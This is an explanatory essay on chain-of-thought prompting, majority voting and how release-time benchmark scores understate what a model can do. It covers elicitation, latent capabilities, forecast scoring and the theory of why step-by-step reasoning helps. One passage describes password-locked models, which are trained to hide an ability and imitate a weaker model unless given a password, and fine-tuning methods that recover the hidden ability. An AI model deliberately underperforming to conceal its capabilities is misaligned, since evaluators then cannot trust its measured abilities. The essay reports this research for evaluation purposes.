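# Chain-of-thought prompting and hidden capabilities in released models: what a release-time score shows and how to score forecasts

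## What is a model's score a score of?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that placing eight worked examples before a question was enough to make existing large models do this, without retraining. On one test of school mathematics, it more than doubled the largest models' scores. Soon afterwards Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised the scores further, also without retraining, by sampling many step-by-step answers to each question and submitting the most common one, a method called self-consistency or majority voting.

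A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The same model can get two very different scores on the same questions, so it is hard to treat a score as a description of the model alone, though people usually quote it that way. This matters especially to forecasters, because many forecasts of AI progress are forecasts of benchmark scores.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens (the prompt), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities using internal numbers called parameters, or weights. The weights stay fixed after training, as *A Philosophical Introduction to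 Language Models* (2024) explains, so a model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense while producing text.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token and generates a single answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most probable token. At temperature zero, sampling is the same as greedy decoding. Two samples for the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different answers, so it is possible to take a majority vote over many samples. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question.

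Prompts also vary. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and established the terms most later work uses. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples of the task, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, because about that many fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further, typically on thousands of examples.

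Chain-of-thought prompting, in its original form, is few-shot prompting with examples that include the working. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved problem about tennis balls that showed only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the solved problem also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

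A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may or may not answer it. Developers usually train it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences. Papers don't always distinguish these models by name. Wei and colleagues write that the models they list as GPT-3 were presumably InstructGPT models. Wang and colleagues use the same name for two other versions, which scored 14.6% and 60.1% on the same test with identical prompts and greedy decoding.

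### Three tests

That test was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person eats (six). Only the final number counts towards the score.

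MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One of the easier problems is to find how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, made up of one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for equivalent ways of writing it. The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Given an hour and no calculator for a sample of 20 problems, a student who dislikes mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

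MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered the questions from practice tests and similar sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). A sample question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. Blind guessing scores 25%, and they estimated that experts would score about 90%. In the original procedure, the model wrote no working. The testers compared the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer.

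Tests have since become much harder. *MathNet* (2026), which collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems, reports a score of 78.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older tests matter here because the early evidence about prompting comes from them.

### A score with two arguments

S(m, e) is the score of model m under elicitation e on a given test. Elicitation means everything people do to get a fixed model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage breaking a task down, tools such as a command line or a web connection, choosing the best of several answers, and software that lets a model revise its work or sets several copies to criticise one another. Light fine-tuning also counts as elicitation. A score's protocol is the full set of conditions behind it, including e, the token budget and the grading.

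In GPT-3's first results on MMLU, the largest version scored 43.9% with up to five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. Guessing would earn 25%, so removing the examples cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third. Both scores are correct, since they are S(m, e) for two values of e.

A release-time score is then S(m, e₀), where e₀ stands for the methods that testers knew and used when the model came out. The best reachable score is

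S*(m) = max over e of S(m, e),

where e ranges over all methods, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Since e₀ is one of these methods, S(m, e₀) can never exceed S*(m). This is true by definition, and it is a statement about scores only. If the test questions were in the model's training data, S(m, e₀) and S*(m) may both be higher than the model's real ability would justify.

The maximum also needs a limit on which prompts count, because a prompt that contained the answer key would earn 100%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) allows only "reasonable" prompts, meaning ones that do not themselves supply the ability being tested. For example, a test of whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Guidelines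 from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead aim to measure what a model could likely do with a plausible amount of later enhancement. They ask evaluators to fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove, and to leave "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, if efforts to fix them have failed. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, and the boundary does look like a matter of judgement.

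Wherever the boundary is drawn, nobody observes S*(m). A better prompt can show that it is higher than people thought, but no number of failed prompts can show that a better one doesn't exist. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly argue that it is difficult to establish that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that brings it out may exist and be hard to find.

### Four grades of "latent"

A latent capability is something a model can do under some elicitation but did not show under the protocol used so far. Latent capabilities differ a great deal in what it takes to bring them out, so it helps to grade them.

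Some capabilities are **reachable by a prompt**. Once somebody has found the right wording, anyone with access to the model can use it with almost no effort or expense. Chain-of-thought prompting is the standard example.

Some right answers are **reachable by more samples**, meaning that they turn up among many attempts but not dependably in any one. Cobbe and colleagues measured this by counting the problems that a model solved at least once in 100 guesses, which is now usually written pass@k, where k is the number of guesses. Turning this into an ordinary score requires a way to pick out the right attempt without seeing the answer key, for example by majority vote or with a second model trained to check solutions. On multiple-choice tests, pass@k can be high by chance, since ten blind guesses at a four-option question will include the right letter about 94% of the time.

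**Reachable by light fine-tuning.** Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, but MMLU took a few hundred examples. The researchers had planted these abilities themselves, and ones that arise in ordinary training may be harder to reach. But *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result for ordinary models. Adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of millions or billions, closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

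When an ability is **reachable only by substantial further training**, calling it "latent" is a stretch, because the training may have taught the ability instead of uncovering it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter. It calls an ability latent only if prompting or steering (intervening on a model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and counts as absent any ability that requires explicit training.

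The boundary between light and substantial training is the least settled of these. Cost is a rough guide. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the fine-tuning behind such enhancements typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. But a low cost does not prove that the model learned nothing new.

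Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure what the model learned more directly. As fine-tuning proceeds, they record the model's loss on each new training example just before it trains on that example. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident right answer costs little and a surprise costs a lot.) From each of these losses they subtract L, the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

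EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

If the model already had the ability, the loss should fall to its final level after a few examples, so the sum stays small. If the model has to learn the task, the loss stays above its final level for many examples and the sum grows. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

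This helps only after somebody has run the fine-tuning. Before then, as Donoway and colleagues note, a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get identical scores under the same simple prompt. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities from models long after their release.

### Forecasting a score

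A capability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible results of a future measurement. For a quantity such as a test score, these form a probability distribution. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below the distribution's median, and 90% likely to fall within its 90% credible interval. At resolution, when the date arrives, somebody applies the question's written rules and declares the outcome.

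*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes one such contest, in which professional forecasters gave distributions for the best score any model would reach on MATH by June 30, 2022. Their combined point estimate was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. The "state of the art" in such a question is the highest S(m, e) over all models and methods known by the date, so gains from a better model and from a better method count equally.

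A forecasting question can be resolved using only the combinations that somebody has tried. In a later survey, the median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was 1.1. The question resolved at 1.13, based on Gemini 3 Pro's results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two rival models might have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them.

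The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scores are averaged over all the forecaster's questions, and lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both "rain" and "no rain", so the original version runs from 0 to 2 and the common modern one from 0 to 1. The Brier score rewards honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20% and a worse score by saying anything else. Saying 0%, for example, gives an expected score of 0.20.

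Suppose that in early 2022 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, would score above 60% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues measured 56.5% with chain-of-thought prompts and greedy decoding. The question then resolves "no", and the forecaster's Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. They measured 74.4% with the same prompts and a majority vote. The question then resolves "yes", and the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times worse, even though the model, the test and the forecast are the same.

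Because S depends on e, and e goes on improving after a model's release, it is unclear what the forecaster predicted and what should count as the outcome. The 20% could have meant S(m, e₀), the score under the methods of the day. It could also have meant the best score anyone would get by some later date, or S*(m), which no test can settle.

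## How much did step-by-step prompting and majority voting raise existing models' scores?

In 2022, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 74.4% with no change to the model's weights. Putting step-by-step worked examples in the prompt added about 39 of those points, and taking a majority vote over 40 samples added the rest. Scores rose much less for smaller models and on easier tests, and sometimes fell.

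### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues compared their chain-of-thought prompt with a standard prompt. Both contained the same solved problems, but the standard prompt left out the working and gave only the answers. They wrote the working by hand and did not tune its wording. They ran both prompts on five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex (a model for writing code) from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The models ranged from 350 million parameters to 540 billion in the largest version of PaLM.

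On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting raised PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9% and Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 7,500 problems and paired with a second model trained to check solutions. PaLM and Codex beat that score with only a handful of examples in the prompt. PaLM is three times the size of GPT-3, however, so this is not a like-for-like comparison of methods.

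The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. On the subset of MAWPS, an older collection of word problems, that needs only one arithmetic operation per problem, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without step-by-step prompting. GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%, which may be noise. On MultiArith, a subset whose problems need several operations, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 94% has little room to improve.

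Results outside arithmetic were more mixed. PaLM's score rose from 7.6% to nearly 100% at joining the last letters of two names, and from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

The gain from step-by-step prompting also depended on model size. Most models under 10 billion parameters did worse with it, because they produced fluent but illogical steps. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM, for example, fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%. Wei and colleagues summarise the method as helping only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, but given the 62-billion-parameter result, that figure is best read as a rule of thumb about the models of 2022.

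The exact wording of the examples usually made a modest difference. LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with steps written by three different researchers, compared with 6.5% when the examples gave only answers. The one striking exception came in early experiments, when the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors couldn't write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third co-author's prompt, the team would have had good reason to think that the model couldn't do it. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what large models can do.

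### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no worked examples, which avoids the objection that examples teach a model how to solve the problems, at least while they are in the prompt. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the model's answer would begin, and used the same sentence for every task.

Their procedure runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the added sentence, and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats all of that text, including the reasoning, and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then takes the first number in the model's reply. Worked examples make the second run unnecessary because they all end in the same way and the model copies their format.

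Kojima and colleagues used text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that Wei and colleagues list as GPT-3. On MultiArith, the model scored 17.7% without the added sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, the sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM's gain on GSM8K was about as large, from 12.5% to 43.0%. Giving text-davinci-002 eight examples with answers but no working helped less than the added sentence, with scores of 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples with working helped more, with scores of 93.0% and 48.7%. Wei and colleagues had got 46.9% on GSM8K with the same model and examples, so differences of a point or two between teams probably mean little.

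The phrase that asks for the final answer also affects the score. Without the added sentence, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% on MultiArith with one phrase and 22.7% with another, a difference too small to explain the 61-point gain. Step-by-step prompting made little difference on two sets of simple arithmetic problems, and on CommonsenseQA the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so the model's arithmetic could not have come from it. The result is therefore one of the clearest early examples of an ability that a model already had and a prompt could elicit.

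### Forty samples and a vote

Greedy decoding commits the model to one line of reasoning, and an early slip can spoil everything after it. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk with their vote over 40 samples, which started from the same worked examples. A program discards the reasoning in each sample and counts only the final answers. If these are a₁, a₂, …, a_N, the submitted answer is

â = the value of a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

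where 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if the i-th answer is a and 0 otherwise.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find how far he travels between them. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues' idea was that different correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect solutions tend to reach different ones.

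The table gives GSM8K scores in per cent for four models that both teams tested. Each team ran the one-answer version separately, so it has two columns.

| Model | Answers only (Wei and colleagues) | Steps, one answer (Wei and colleagues) | Steps, one answer (Wang and colleagues) | Steps, vote over 40 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
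| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Weaker models gained fewer percentage points from voting, with UL2 gaining 3.2 and PaLM 17.9. Relative to its starting score, though, UL2 gained more, rising by more than three-quarters while PaLM rose by about a third. The gain in points is the relevant measure for forecasting whether a model will pass some threshold.

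Generating 40 samples takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one, but Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the gain. They also tried giving more weight to solutions that the model rated as more probable. PaLM scored 74.1% that way, no better than the 74.4% from a plain count. In another variant, they put the worked examples in 40 different orders, generated one greedy answer for each order and took a vote. LaMDA scored 19.2% with this method, compared with 27.7% when the 40 answers came from sampling, so variety in the reasoning seems to matter more than the number of votes.

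### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.15. A single sample is right only 40% of the time, but the right answer is still the most common one, so a vote over many samples will usually pick it.

With three samples, the right answer wins outright if it turns up at least twice, which has probability 0.352. All three samples may also differ, with the right answer among them (probability 0.324), and a random tie-break then picks it a third of the time, adding 0.108. The vote is therefore right 46% of the time with three samples, about 55% with five, and about 95% with forty.

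Now suppose one wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the right answer still has 0.4. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over 40 samples about 37%, and a vote over 1,000 only about 4%. More samples make the result worse because the vote converges on the most common answer, which is wrong here.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give bounds on how fast this happens. Let p₁ be the probability of the right answer and p₂, …, p_K the probabilities of the wrong ones, and let N be the number of independent samples. If p₁ is the largest, then

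P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), summing over the wrong answers k = 2, …, K.

If instead some wrong answer k is more probable than the right one, then

P(vote is right) ≤ exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²).

The chance that the majority vote misses the most probable answer shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, and it shrinks faster when the gap in probability between that answer and the others is larger.

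The square roots come from a standard argument. Take one wrong answer k, and let D be its number of votes minus the right answer's. For any t > 0, the probability that D is zero or more is at most the expected value of exp(tD). Each sample adds 1 to D with probability pₖ, subtracts 1 with probability p₁, and otherwise leaves it alone, so this expected value is

(1 − p₁ − pₖ + pₖeᵗ + p₁e⁻ᵗ)ᴺ.

It is smallest when eᵗ = √(p₁/pₖ), where it equals (1 − (√p₁ − √pₖ)²)ᴺ. Since 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ, this is at most exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²). Summing this over all wrong answers gives the first bound, and swapping the roles of the two answers gives the second.

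In the example with four wrong answers at 0.15, (√0.4 − √0.15)² is about 0.060. The bound guarantees that a vote is right at least 64% of the time with 40 samples and at least 99% of the time with 100. The true figure for 40 samples is about 95%, so the bound is conservative. With a wrong answer at 0.45, the squared gap is only about 0.0015, so the vote needs a great many samples to settle on the more likely answer. Even with 1,000 samples, the bound guarantees only that the vote is right at most 23% of the time.

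A benchmark contains questions of both kinds. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of samples grows, a model's voting score on a whole test converges to the share of questions on which the right answer is its most probable final answer. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to the answer. Greedy decoding follows only one line, so it can miss an answer that many individually unlikely lines would have reached, as it did with Henry's bike trip. PaLM's 74.4% is therefore roughly the share of GSM8K problems on which the right number was the model's most common answer, and sampling 4,000 solutions instead of 40 would probably have added little.

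### When the most common answer is wrong

On hard tests, majority voting often makes a model less likely to answer a question correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on every question of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall scores still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting produced very large gains on a minority of questions, up to 66 percentage points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

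How well voting works also depends on whether a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3, which can answer directly or after a long stretch of reasoning, using the same weights. For questions that the model got wrong more than once, Althoubi estimated the chance that two wrong answers would be identical. On 500 problems from MATH, turning reasoning on raised this chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests.

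This makes the errors more like one wrong answer at 0.45 than four at 0.15 each, which should make voting less effective. The effect on the total was small, though, because the model also made far fewer errors with reasoning on. Across eight models on the same MATH problems, a vote over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the marks the models were still missing, whether or not they reasoned first.

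A quarter of the missing marks was many points in 2022 but is very few for a model that already scores near 100%. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH problems with one answer per problem and 99.6% with 15. The study was small, and a second model, not a vote-counting program, chose the most consistent answer, but it would be hard for any method to add much to 98%.

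### Tasks on which models had looked stuck

GSM8K might have been a special case, since arithmetic clearly benefits from step-by-step working. A broader test came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how researchers made a subset, BIG-Bench Hard, by dropping every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater, along with tasks that were awkward to score or had too few examples. The 23 remaining tasks included working out dates and evaluating logical expressions.

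Those earlier results came from prompts that asked for the answer directly. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) gave existing models worked examples that included the reasoning steps. PaLM then beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex did so on 17.

The change in the scaling curves is more important for forecasting. A scaling curve plots score against model size, and people extend it to predict how larger models will score. In a task called Web of Lies, the model reads a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, then says whether the last person is truthful. When models answered directly, those of every size scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. When they wrote out their steps first, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest models to nearly 100% for the largest. Anyone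 extending the direct-answer curve would have predicted that larger models would still score about 50%, even though the largest existing model could already do the task by writing out steps.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version scored about the same with either prompt. Between that version and the 540-billion-parameter one, the score rose by 13 points when the prompt's examples gave only answers and by about 53 points when they included steps. The larger the model, the more the answer-only prompt understated what it could do, so the error was largest for the models that forecasters cared about most.

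### The same tests in 2026

Models now score close to the maximum on all of these tests. In November 2026, *No Second Run* reported 92.8% on GSM8K for a base model with 30 billion parameters, a size at which chain-of-thought prompting had barely worked four years earlier. DeepSeek reports 92.6% on GSM8K, 87.5% on BIG-Bench Hard and 64.5% on MATH for the base version of V4-Pro, a much larger model. Only base models still seem to have much room to improve on MATH, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%.

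Developers have largely stopped reporting BIG-Bench Hard for their finished models. In May 2026, the highest score on LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Hard* leaderboard, which collects published results, was still 93.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced each of the benchmark's 23 tasks with a harder version. The best models at first averaged 9.8% to 44.8% on the new benchmark, depending on the type of model. By May 2026, the top score on LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard was 74.4%, from Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

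The step-by-step prompts of 2022 are now routine. According to its appendix, *TuringLLM* (2026) used four worked examples with steps for GSM8K, and three plus the instruction "Let's think step by step" for BIG-Bench Hard. A base model's GSM8K score at release is now normally measured with chain-of-thought prompting, so adding the same prompt later can't raise it by forty points.

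## Why does writing out the steps help, and when does it not?

A step-by-step prompt changes several things at once, so a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which change raised it. Wei and colleagues separated these changes by testing three altered prompts on the largest LaMDA model. That model had scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answer-only examples and 14.3% with worked steps.

### Equations, dots and late steps

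The first altered prompt had LaMDA write only an equation before its answer. LaMDA scored 5.4%, so having an equation to evaluate doesn't account for the gain. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20, and the model has to find his total. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation uses minutes where it needs points. LaMDA also evaluated it incorrectly, since it equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When LaMDA wrote out the steps in words, it found 5 points for the second half and then the total of 9. Equations alone did help on MAWPS, where problems are often short enough to translate directly into an equation, and raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%. Full steps raised it to 57.9%.

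The second prompt replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. Each extra token gives the model more computation, so the dots should have helped if computation alone explained the benefit of writing out steps. With this prompt, LaMDA scored 6.4%. The test is weaker than it looks because the row of dots was usually shorter than a worded solution and nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots. Some newer models do gain a little from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task of recalling two values and adding them. On the same task, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%.

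In the third prompt, the examples contained the same steps but put them after the answer. LaMDA scored 6.1% with this prompt, so to benefit, it had to write the steps before the answer. If the steps helped only by getting the model to use relevant knowledge, their position shouldn't matter much.

### A fixed number of layers

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use all the earlier tokens at once, so a transformer does much of its work in parallel. But each layer needs the output of the one below, so the number of layers, L, limits how many operations can build on one another in a single pass. A longer question adds more parallel work but doesn't raise that limit.

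Writing out the steps removes this limit because the software feeds each new token back in at the bottom of the stack, where the next pass can use it. After T tokens, a chain of dependent operations can be about L × T long. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure of the dots to the fact that they carry no intermediate result back to the bottom.

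Take a coin that starts heads up and passes along a line of n people, each of whom may flip it. Let xᵢ be 1 if person i flips it and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 0 for heads and 1 for tails after person i's turn. Then s₀ = 0 and

sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ (mod 2).

For the turns 1, 0, 1, 1, a model that writes out the states produces 1, 1, 0, 1 and answers "tails". Each step needs only the previous state and one new turn. A model that answers immediately has to combine all n turns within L layers.

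Whether the model can do this in one pass depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer that rounds every number to a fixed number of bits must fail once the line is long enough. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of n, one pass is enough, because the model can count the flips and check whether the total is odd.

Shuffling five objects is a cleaner case because the order of the shuffles matters, so counting them doesn't help. A model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and longer lists need more rounds, but the model has a fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task directly for lists of every length, even with the more generous precision, but that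 one can solve it by writing out the arrangement after each shuffle. The impossibility result assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe. This means roughly that circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size can solve problems that circuits of fixed depth cannot. When the team trained small transformers to answer directly, most scored about 20%, no better than guessing one position in five.

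How much the model writes also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any machine that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of a fixed set of states, as in the coin problem. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

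*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies problems closer to school mathematics. Under the same assumption, a transformer of fixed depth that evaluates arithmetic expressions directly would have to grow in size faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. But a five-layer transformer of constant size can evaluate them by writing out the solution step by step.

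These results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and they don't show that training finds it. The limits apply only to long inputs. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, and Wei and colleagues' main coin test involved two possible flips. LaMDA scored 49.0% on that test when it answered directly and 99.6% when it wrote out the steps. Tracking two flips cannot require more layers than a model that size has, and the largest PaLM could solve the same test directly. Much of the gain from writing out steps in 2022 therefore probably had another cause.

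### Facts seldom seen together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look for the cause in the training data. Suppose somebody asks a model about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has seen often. If A is the country, B the capital and C the climate, it replaces a poor direct estimate of P(C | A) with

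P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A),

which holds when B carries all the information that A gives about C.

To test this, they trained transformers on artificial data about 100 linked variables, showing only a few of the variables in each training sample. They then asked the models to estimate the probability of one variable's value given another's, for pairs that had never appeared together in training. The estimates were more accurate when the models generated intermediate variables first, but only if the training samples had grouped closely linked variables.

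This fits the school problems well. A model has probably seen 3 + 6 = 9 thousands of times, but it may never have seen a particular cafeteria problem with its answer. This also fits the lack of any gain on single-operation problems, which have no series of steps to write out.

The account doesn't by itself explain why small models gained so little. Part of the reason may be that one wrong step can make the whole solution wrong. If each step is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a four-step solution is right only 13% of the time. At 95% per step, it is right 81% of the time. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that most involved a misunderstanding or a missing step. The largest PaLM avoided many of these errors.

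### Worked examples with bad logic

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether worked examples teach a model how to reason by rewriting the examples so that their logic made no sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The normal example adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same 39.

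On 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, 48.5% with examples that included valid reasoning steps, and 39.5% when those steps were invalid. Invalid steps gave about 73% of the improvement that valid steps did. Even with invalid examples, the model's own reasoning was almost always sound when it reached the right answer. Relevance mattered much more than validity. When the steps in the examples had nothing to do with their questions, the score fell to 11.0%, below the answer-only score.

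*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports a similar result for Codex. Averaged over all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model scored slightly lower with invalid examples than with valid ones. The paper also reports errors in the original prompts for at least three tasks, including the statement that (−61) × (−3) is 123.

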